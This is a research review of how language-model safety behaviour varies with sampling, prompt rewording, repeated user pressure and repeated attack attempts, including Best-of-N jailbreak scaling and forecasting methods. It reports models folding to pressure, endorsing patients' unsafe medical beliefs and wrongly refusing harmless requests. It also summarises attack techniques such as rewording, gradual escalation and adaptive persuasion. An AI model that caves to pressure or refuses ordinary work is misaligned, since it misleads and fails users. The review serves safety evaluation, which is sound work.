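Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives sampling many more chances to change whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the reasoning affects that decision or merely follows from it. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts at temperature 0.6. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. A judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

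Fixing the reasoning chain made answers vary less in every model, so the prompt alone did not determine the decision. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS 20B, whose decision was almost fixed once it had written its reasoning.

To find where in the reasoning this happens, the researchers picked 32 prompts on which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model write ten new endings from each cut. In the DeepSeek model, most of the variation disappeared early, often after one sentence. On a request about identity theft, two opening sentences restated the request in nearly the same words, but over 15 runs each, one led to an average score of 0.98 and the other to 0.00. The opening that led to refusals mentioned that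 someone was asking. Both openings had similar effects in another small model that DeepSeek had trained on the same larger model's output.

So the first few words sampled can flip such a model's decision. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only if the most probable opening leads to a refusal. If it doesn't, greedy decoding will choose the wrong opening every time.

GPT-OSS 20B settled its decisions more gradually. Ri and colleagues could usually predict a refusal from a model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, in models including GPT-OSS 20B. Both findings can hold because Ri and colleagues' classifier mostly had to tell different prompts apart, while Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts whose outcome varied from run to run. A model can be predictable on most requests and still decide late on the hardest ones. GPT-OSS may differ from the DeepSeek model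 because it learned to reason about safety rules explicitly, while the DeepSeek model only imitated another model's text. The two models also differ in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

### Rewording a harmful request

Rewording a prompt can cause wrongful compliance, in which the model gives harmful help it should have refused, or wrongful refusal, in which it turns down a harmless request. Wrongful compliance endangers other people, while wrongful refusal makes the model less useful to the person asking. A study of one error can't replace a study of the other, because a model that refuses everything would never comply wrongfully but would refuse every harmless request.

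Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied wrongful compliance in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They made four alternative versions of each of 370 harmful prompts, three of them by machine translation, and sent all five versions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero. A judge counted a reply as unsafe only if it gave useful harmful content.

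Averaged over the five models, the unsafe rate was between 8% and 13% for every version. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded set and the original, only six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. A tester who compared only the overall rates might conclude that wording hardly matters.

But the prompts that drew unsafe replies differed from version to version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 14.9% of the prompts as originally written, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0% of prompts drew a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe reply in at least one other. On average, testing a single version found only about 53% of the prompts that drew an unsafe reply in any of the five.

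Five attempts are likely to turn up more failures than one by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, still at temperature zero. DeepSeek's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 prompts went from a safe response to an unsafe one in either model. With new wordings, 9.2% did so in GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% in DeepSeek-V3, so the change in wording was responsible. Larsen found higher flip rates at temperature zero, perhaps partly because the models were smaller and the judge's own replies were randomly sampled.

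*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of two GPT-4-series models, found a similar contrast between overall refusal rates and results for individual prompts. Both models refused in more than 94% of over 3,200 runs with slightly altered prompts. Yet for about a third of the prompts that a model had refused, it failed to refuse at least once after a small change that kept the meaning. This share is well above the 5 to 13% of Zhou and colleagues, but it counts any non-refusal, which is a looser criterion than giving useful harmful content. The type of output requested seemed to matter more than the phrasing.

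### Rewording a harmless request

Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 harmless prompts that sound risky. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one other. The harmless and harmful prompts covered different subjects, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that rewording can turn a model's answers into refusals as well as its refusals into answers.

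Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, call it semantic confusion when a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and rejects another. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts, by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless requests and filtering the results. For each refused prompt $r$, they find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, and compute a Confusion Index

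$$\mathrm{CI}(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a}\bigl[\,0.4\,D(a,r) + 0.1\,P(a,r) + 0.5\,\Delta(a,r)\,\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over those five accepted prompts. $D$ is the average difference in meaning between their tokens and those of $r$, as measured from the numerical vectors that represent them. $P$ is the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, and $\Delta$ is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a whole text is under the model. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

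Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the harmless prompts, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often and differ sharply in how consistently they do it. They may well be right, but the hundredfold difference in Confusion Rate exaggerates the evidence. The models' average indices were much closer, at 0.737 and 0.670, and the threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average.

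The index is also an odd measure of contradiction because it rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike in the model's processing, which should make a contradiction less serious. A more direct measure would be the share of requests for which a model accepts some paraphrases and refuses others.

Wording may matter less than other causes of wrongful refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open models classify texts as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. They varied the persona (15 kinds), the task and the wording (nine versions), and used greedy decoding. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B.

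Wording has a small effect on average but a larger one in some cases. Six of the 16 models refused less than 1% of the time even on the offensiveness task, so wording could not change their refusal rates much. Llama3-8B refused 23% of the time on that task overall, but 55% when the prompt left the form of the answer open. Some of the nine prompt versions told the model to reply with only a label, so they changed the answer format as well as the phrasing.

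In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects that come up in criminal law, at temperature zero. When the user claimed to be counsel working for a national supreme court, refusals rose from 7.3% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.7% to 21.8% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 5.6% to 12.2% in Apertus 8B. Qwen 3 8B's refusal rate hardly changed. On paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments in English, Llama's refusal rate rose from 19% to 69% with the claim, while Gemma refused almost nothing with or without it.

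Stating a profession does more than reword a prompt, because it adds information. To test whether the exact phrasing mattered, the researchers paraphrased the statements and repeated the test on the 200 English prompts about sexual matters. Llama's refusals barely changed, with 12 and 11 for the two versions of the lawyer's statement. In Apertus, the paraphrase raised refusals from 34 to 57. Both versions produced far more refusals than no statement at all, but the size of the increase depended on the wording. A court choosing between models could rely on the finding that such statements increase refusals in Apertus, but it would have to measure the rate with the wording its own staff use.

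### Do the results apply to frontier models?

None of these studies tested the most capable models of 2026. Larsen's largest model has 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. Howard and colleagues used newer models, but none above 27 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested much larger models, but those date from 2024 and 2025.

The same mechanism should apply to other models. Any model that samples its replies can refuse on one draw and comply on another if both outcomes have a real chance, and any model can respond differently to different wording. The rates may not generalize, because they vary widely even among small models tested in the same way.

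Larger or newer models don't reliably make steadier decisions. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, rewording increased failures the most in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that wrongful refusals nearly disappeared in later Llama and Qwen models but increased from the first generation of Gemma to the second. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma2-9B.

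Hosted frontier models also often run behind input and output filters, whereas tests of open models usually examine the model alone. A filter can catch an unsafe reply that the model produces in only some samples, which would lower the rate of wrongful compliance. It can also add wrongful refusals by blocking harmless requests because of their wording.

Outside testers can't repeat the temperature experiments on hosted models that fix their decoding settings. They can still word each harmful request in several ways and send each version many times, at the settings customers get. That would measure the effects of sampling and wording together, which the temperature-zero tests of Zhou and colleagues could not do.

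## Does safe behaviour hold when a user keeps pushing?

Safe behaviour often breaks down when a user keeps pushing, and the outcome depends more on what the user is pushing for than on how they word it. In a test of 20 models on medical questions, 5.9% of first replies agreed with the patient's unsafe belief, but 75.7% did after four rounds of pressure. Eight models gave in only 1.3% of the time when a user pushed wrong answers to simple factual questions. Newer models generally give in less than older ones, with some clear exceptions.

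### Each turn changes the prompt

Before each reply in a conversation, the model receives the transcript so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user repeats a request ten times in one conversation, each reply after the first therefore depends on the ones before it, whereas replies to the same request in ten new conversations are independent draws from one distribution.

Let $h_t$ be the chance that a model which has held its position so far folds at turn $t$. The chance that it folds at some point in $T$ turns is

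$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

If the user sent the same prompt in a new conversation each time, every $h_t$ would equal the prompt's failure probability. Within one conversation, $h_t$ can rise as the user keeps pushing, or fall because the model's earlier refusals are part of the text it is continuing.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, analysed about 18,600 conversations in which a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or an opinion three times. The model ended up agreeing in 13.2% of them, and in 84% of those cases the agreement began right after the first push, so the chance of conceding at that point was about 11%. If the second and third pushes had been equally effective, about 30% of the conversations would have included a concession, but only 16.5% did. Models give way immediately on some questions and never on others, so the conversations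 in which a model resists the first push are mostly about questions on which it wasn't going to concede. The lower rate after the first push therefore doesn't prove that resisting once makes a model firmer.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives more direct evidence that earlier turns affect whether a model answers. It put the same 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, after different openings. Each question asked for a negative opinion about some type of institution. All nine models were less likely to answer if they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, with drops of 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. After refusing an unrelated request, Claude Opus 5 was 16.8 points more likely to answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 30.5 points less likely. A test that sends each prompt in a new conversation can't measure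 these effects.

Jordan also cites a multilingual study in which the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Part of this drop may be because the requests that models refuse at first are the ones they are best at refusing.

### How often models fold

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) ran nine scripted conversations with 60 models from 13 companies. Each script has four user messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies. The user insists on something false, asks for a document the model shouldn't write (such as a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take), or wants encouragement for a bad plan. Parikh ran each script twice per model at temperature 1.0, and six language models labeled each transcript as held or folded.

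The two runs had the same outcome 90% of the time on the first three scripts and 92% of the time on six that Parikh added later. Models gave in to the user in 22% of the first set of conversations and 34% of the second. If every conversation had the same independent chance of ending this way, two runs would have matched only about 66% and 55% of the time. So the model and the script mostly determine the outcome, but the outcome changed between runs in roughly one case in ten.

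Newer and more capable models folded less. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of general ability, was -0.64 on the first set and -0.69 on the second. A value of -1 would mean that a more capable model always folded less than a less capable one. The correlation with release date was similar, at -0.67 on the first set. Because newer models are also more capable, Parikh can't tell whether release date or capability matters. The trend also appears among models from the same company, so it doesn't simply reflect which companies made the newest models.

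| Company | Fold rate, first three scripts | Fold rate, six later scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8% | 7% |
| Google | 25% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 38% |
| Meta | 38% | 58% |

xAI's models folded in 12% of conversations on the later scripts.

These figures don't estimate how often models fold in ordinary use. Parikh decided which position a model should keep in each script, without checking that choice against users' views or company policies. Parikh also chose the six later scripts from eight candidates because a trial group of 11 models split on them. A script on which every model holds doesn't help compare models, but leaving such scripts out raises the fold rates.

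The company differences also depend heavily on one script, in which a nursing student plans to drop out in the final semester to run an online shop. Models folded in 83% of those conversations. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in both runs, and seven of them folded on no other script. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models warned the user twice, then apologized for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counts this as folding but accepts that a reasonable person might do the same. On the first three scripts, the differences between companies were not statistically significant.

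Giving in to a user on medical advice can do more direct harm. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for instance that a symptom needing urgent care can wait. A physician checked the safe position for every case. They tested 20 models at temperature zero. Two were proprietary, GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the 18 open ones ranged in size from models smaller than Gemma-3-4B to GPT-OSS-120B.

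| Turn | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At turn 3, 46.3% of replies neither agreed with the belief nor clearly rejected it, so the dip at that turn was not a recovery. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 86.8% of conversations. The figure was 50.3% for GPT-5.4-Mini, the best model, and 99.9% for Gemma-3-4B. Half of the runs included an instruction to ignore the user's later comments. With a plain prompt, this instruction reduced unsafe replies from 58.0% to 43.9%. It helps, but much of the problem remains for other remedies, such as training for consistency, to address.

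A judge model, Qwen3-32B, labeled all 240,000 replies. Two people also labeled 500 replies from one of the 20 models, and agreement among them and the judge averaged 92.5%. Qwen3-32B might be biased when judging the five models from its own family. For those models, a Llama judge gave the same verdict on unsafe agreement for 82 to 91% of replies, depending on the model.

Joy and Farhan also tested how much the results depended on sampling and on the order of the four kinds of pressure. They reran four models at temperature 0.7 with two seeds. Labels for individual replies often changed, but the average turn at which a model first gave in moved by only about a fifth of a turn. Shuffling the order of the pressure made five of the six models tested somewhat safer, but all six except GPT-5.4-Mini still gave unsafe replies at least 44.6% of the time.

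### Brief and lasting concessions

After a model gives in to a user, it may keep agreeing or return to its original position, and both were common in MedPRESS. In half of the conversations, every reply from the first unsafe one onwards was unsafe, although this includes the 5.8% in which the model first gave in at the last turn and had no chance to recover. In another 37%, the model stopped agreeing at some point after its first unsafe reply, but often agreed again later.

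The type of pressure affects how long a concession lasts. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took 216 exam-style cases that GPT-4o had diagnosed correctly and repeated the same objection for ten rounds. When the objection was bare disagreement, GPT-4o left the correct answer at least once in 22.7% of cases. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, it did so in only 16.0% of cases, but it spent 5.79 rounds away from its original diagnosis per change of answer, compared with 1.16 under bare disagreement.

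That fivefold difference comes mostly from how often GPT-4o changed its answer. When it did change, the reported averages work out to about four changes and 4.5 rounds away from the original answer under bare disagreement, as the model switched back and forth. When the user named a wrong answer, the averages work out to one change and 6.3 rounds, so the model typically switched once and stayed with the new answer. Despite these fewer changes, slightly more answers were wrong by the tenth round when the user named a wrong answer (15.9%) than under bare disagreement (13.4%).

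Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, propose measuring "trough duration", the number of consecutive turns in which a model gives unsafe advice before it recovers. They ran three OpenAI models through ten-turn emotional conversations, five times each at temperature 1.0. In one script, a manipulative user tried to extract unsafe medical advice, and all three models' safety scores fell sharply at the second turn. GPT-4o then alternated between lapses and recoveries. GPT-5-mini's scores fell about as far but recovered faster, and o4-mini's stayed low the longest.

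The paper's text gives o4-mini's trough as five turns but a chart caption gives seven, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact length. The scores come from an automated tool owned by the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet compared them with human experts' ratings.

Trough duration is useful because a user may see a correction before acting on one bad reply, but is less likely to question advice that stays the same for five turns. It shouldn't replace a count of conversations with any unsafe reply because, as Joy and Farhan point out, one unsafe turn can be enough to support a harmful action.

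### Which kinds of pressure matter

Yang and colleagues tested eight models with reasoning turned off, on 200 questions and 13 forms of pressure. One form was plain repetition, eight added a logical fallacy such as an appeal to authority or popularity, and four added an emotional appeal. The models agreed in 15.0% of conversations with repetition alone, compared with 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals, so the added persuasion did not increase agreement.

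The question mattered far more. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which conversations would end in agreement, then removed one factor at a time. Its fit, on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average rate, was 0.523. Removing the type of question lowered this by 0.485, removing the identity of the model by 0.139, and removing the type of pressure by 0.009. (These losses overlap, so they add up to more than the total.)

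Models adopted the user's wrong answer on 1.3% of simple facts, 6.4% of logic puzzles where a single clue refuted it, and 29.7% of puzzles where refuting it took at least four clues. They endorsed the user's position in 13.1% of conversations about contested policies and 77.0% of those about personal choices. Many of the personal choices were trivial, such as whether to take a bath or a walk, so agreeing with the user about them is hardly a safety failure.

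Most concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. The models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually got wrong, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they usually got right. When Yang and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to maximum reasoning, both solved nearly all the hard puzzles they finished and never adopted a wrong answer. On personal choices, more reasoning reduced Sonnet 5's agreement from 44.2% to 25.2% but left Luna's at about 90%.

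Refusing a harmful request is probably more like answering the policy questions than solving the puzzles, because the model has no answer to work out and relies on what it was trained to decline. On the policy questions, Grok-4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%.

Zhu and colleagues found that the form of pressure can strongly affect whether a model keeps a correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned 1.4% of its correct diagnoses when one physician disagreed and named a wrong answer, and 22.0% when three physicians did. In a separate test, adding a fabricated medical argument for the wrong answer raised the rate from 1.2% to 31.2%. Stating that a clinical guideline supported the model's diagnosis reduced the effect of group pressure to 1.3% or less.

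The two findings are compatible if pressure works mainly where the model can't easily check the claim. Yang and colleagues averaged over many questions that models either never or almost always concede, so the wording could make little difference. A hard diagnosis is more open to doubt, and if three physicians really had agreed, as reported, that would be evidence about it.

Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. On the 60 opinion questions, the technique raised Claude Opus 5's rate of answering from 29.3% to 65.8% but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. Three other Claude models also answered more often, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered less often, and two models showed no significant change.

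Jordan also tried the technique as a jailbreak, using requests from public test sets that a model had refused on some draws and answered on others. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique did not make any of the six models tested significantly more likely to comply, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Gradual escalation, where the user works up from harmless requests to harmful ones, is much more effective. Jordan cites two earlier studies in which it reached average attack success rates of 84 to 94%.

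Unlike a determined person, the scripted users in these experiments don't adapt to what the model says. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, included an adaptive persuader, a second model that read the conversation and wrote each new objection. The targets were nine models acting as judges, which classified texts for safety, toxicity and other properties. Asking again, or changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Falsely claiming for ten turns that other reviewers disagreed changed 19 to 71%, depending on the task. The adaptive persuaders changed 62 to 91% when a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded, and a single persuader changed about half.

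Scripted objections changed few more of the judges' verdicts after the first two to four turns, but the adaptive persuader kept changing more through the tenth. Yang and colleagues' finding that most concessions come at the first push may therefore apply only to users who repeat themselves. Most changes moved away from the correct label, 56 to 63% of them under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive pressure.

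The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the share that changed under adaptive pressure was about the same. For a guardrail, the higher rates matter only if users can argue with the judge, for example by appealing a moderation decision. Users can't do this when a filter classifies each message only once.

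### Why the fold rates differ so widely

Two of these studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning turned off. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it almost never abandoned a simple fact, and the true rate at which it does so is very unlikely to exceed 4%. In MedPRESS, 66.1% of its replies supported the patient's unsafe belief. The model's age can't explain that gap, so differences in the tasks and scoring rules must account for most of it.

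Each of the simple facts, such as the boiling point of water, has one short correct answer. The beliefs in MedPRESS are about what a patient should do, and a model can agree with part of them. If a patient says that waiting was fine last time, the model may accept that as a reason to wait again. The scoring rules widen the gap, because Yang and colleagues count a concession only if the model commits to the wrong answer in its last reply, while Joy and Farhan's judge counts any reply that supports the unsafe belief, even if it also contains warnings. The stricter rule makes sense for medical advice, because a patient may hear the permission and ignore the warning.

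The scoring rule can also change the result within a single study. The unsafe rate in MedPRESS is 50.5% across all replies, 75.7% across final replies, and 86.8% across conversations if one unsafe reply makes a conversation unsafe. In Parikh's script about the nursing student, the model withdrew its warning without endorsing the plan in 87% of the folds. If only endorsements counted, the fold rate would drop from 83% to about 11%. However, this narrower rule barely affects the trend across generations. The correlation between folding and capability is then -0.67 on both sets of scripts, so the trend is more reliable than any particular fold rate.

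Some of the folds Parikh recorded also happened before the user pushed. On the doctor's note script, 94% of the folds came in the model's first reply. These were ordinary compliance with a request the model should have declined, and a single-prompt test would have caught them.

Newer models aren't better under every kind of pressure. GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are among the newest models in MedPRESS, yet one had the lowest rate of unsafe replies and the other the third highest. When Zhu and colleagues told models that three physicians disagreed, without naming another answer, GPT-4o abandoned 9.7% of its correct diagnoses and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 39.8%. Keeman and Keeman found that the average score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.4 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. A company that switches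 to a newer model therefore needs to repeat its multi-turn tests, using the kinds of pressure its users are likely to apply.

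## How does a small failure rate grow with repeated attempts?

A small chance of failure on one attempt can become a near certainty over many. If a model has a 1% chance of replying unsafely to a prompt, someone who sends that prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. An average failure rate of 1% over many prompts may grow much less with repeated attempts, because it could come from a few prompts that always fail. Researchers can forecast the growth from a small test if they know how failure probabilities vary between prompts, but the forecasts assume that attackers don't learn from their failed attempts.

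### The chance of at least one failure

If a prompt has failure probability $p$, a single reply is safe with probability $1-p$. When someone sends the prompt in $N$ separate conversations, the replies are independent draws, so the chance that all of them are safe is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $N$ times. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe reply}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

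For $p = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, $0.99^{100}$ is 0.366, so the chance is 63.4%.

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is very close to $e^{-pN}$, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply depends almost entirely on $pN$, the expected number of unsafe replies. That chance is 63% when $pN$ is 1 and 95% when $pN$ is 3. If a developer cuts a prompt's failure probability to a tenth, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

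| Failure probability | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The same arithmetic applies to a whole service. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. On average, the model produces one harmful reply a day. The paper's formula, which multiplies $p$ by $N$, also gives 1 as the chance of at least one harmful reply on any given day. The true chance is 63%, because some days bring two or three and others none. The formula approximates that chance only when the product is small.

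Angell and colleagues also measured the growth directly. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models and drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
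| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from switching from greedy decoding to sampling, but for every model the share kept rising as more samples were drawn. Judge errors can inflate such figures, since every extra reply is another chance of a false positive. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 replies to each of 50 harmful requests. The success rate was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the judge, and about 42% on an informal reading by hand.

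### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful prompts and finds an average failure rate of 1%, so ASR@1 is 1%. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, ASR@100 is 63%. If one prompt always fails and the other 99 never do, ASR@100 is 1%. If ten prompts each fail 10% of the time and the other 90 never fail, ASR@100 is about 10%.

Because ASR@N counts requests, further unsafe replies to the same request add nothing. For failure probabilities that vary between requests, the expected rate is

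$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^N\bigr]$$

where the average runs over the requests. For a given average failure probability, this is highest when every request has the same one. Anyone who puts an average failure rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ therefore gets an upper limit on ASR@N, which may be far too high.

The average failure probability, $\bar p$, is enough to calculate the chance of at least one unsafe reply when each attempt uses a request picked at random from the set. For $N$ attempts, that chance is $1-(1-\bar p)^N$, however the failures are distributed. All three sets of prompts would give 63% for 100 random picks. A company can use the average to estimate the chance that anything will go wrong today, provided that today's requests resemble the ones it tested. To learn how many different harmful requests a persistent attacker could get answered, it needs the failure probability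 of each one.

### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that attack success grows in a regular way with the number of attempts, $N$. For most of the models they tested, once most requests had received at least one unsafe answer, the share that had received none fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-b}$, with a constant $b$ that depended on the model. This power law is puzzling because if a single request has probability $p$ of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt, its chance of never getting one is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster.

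Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to variation in failure probability between requests. If a quarter of the requests have a failure probability of 10% per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%, the share of requests still unbroken is 81% after ten attempts, 57% after 100 and 32% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more group and barely affects the groups with much lower failure probabilities.

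After $N$ attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those whose failure probability is below about $1/N$. The shape of the curve at large $N$ therefore depends on how many requests have failure probabilities very close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of failure probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

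They checked this against the 2024 data on 159 harmful requests. The curve for each request was exponential, as the formula predicts. The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose attack success rate rose faster than any power law. Attacks on that model succeeded for every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in the average.

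### Forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000

A tester who knows how failure probabilities are distributed across requests can calculate ASR@N without making all N attempts. SABER, Feng and colleagues' forecasting method, assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose density at a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. When $\alpha$ is small, many requests have failure probabilities close to 0, so attacks on them almost never work. When $\beta$ is small, many have probabilities close to 1. The average failure probability, which is also ASR@1, is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

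Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives an exact result:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$ for whole $n$. For large $N$ the last fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which leaves

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

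This is the power law again, with $\alpha$ as its exponent.

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in their simulations. With these values, ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The constant $\Gamma(4.4)/\Gamma(4)$ is about 1.69, and $100^{-0.4}$ is about 0.158, so the unbroken share after 100 attempts is 27% and ASR@100 is about 73%. After 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 11% and ASR@1000 is about 89%. Every further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by about 0.4. If every request had the same 9% chance of failure on each attempt, ASR@100 would be 99.99%.

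The approximation doesn't work when there are very few attempts. At $N=1$ it gives a success rate of minus 69%, and at $N=10$ it gives 33%, while the exact formula gives 41%.

To make a forecast, a tester tries each request $n$ times, counts the successes and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The version of SABER that usually performed best then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

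$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, according to both the abstract and the 12 errors in the results table, although the introduction gives 1.25.

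A simpler forecast was off by 12.04 points on average. It estimates a request's failure probability $p$ as the share of its 100 attempts that succeeded, then calculates the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts as $1-(1-p)^N$. If none of the 100 attempts succeeded, the forecast is zero for any $N$. But a request with a failure probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

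SABER also tends to underestimate risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, it forecast 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, and the authors suspect that some of the others had too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The evaluation covers only a tenfold increase in attempts, on two models much less capable than frontier models.

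Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, breaking 95% of the requests would take about 6,600 attempts on each. For three of their combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict the number needed to reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. In discussing this calculation, they state that a small $\alpha$ means rapid growth, but their law implies the opposite, since $N^{-\alpha}$ falls slowly when $\alpha$ is small.

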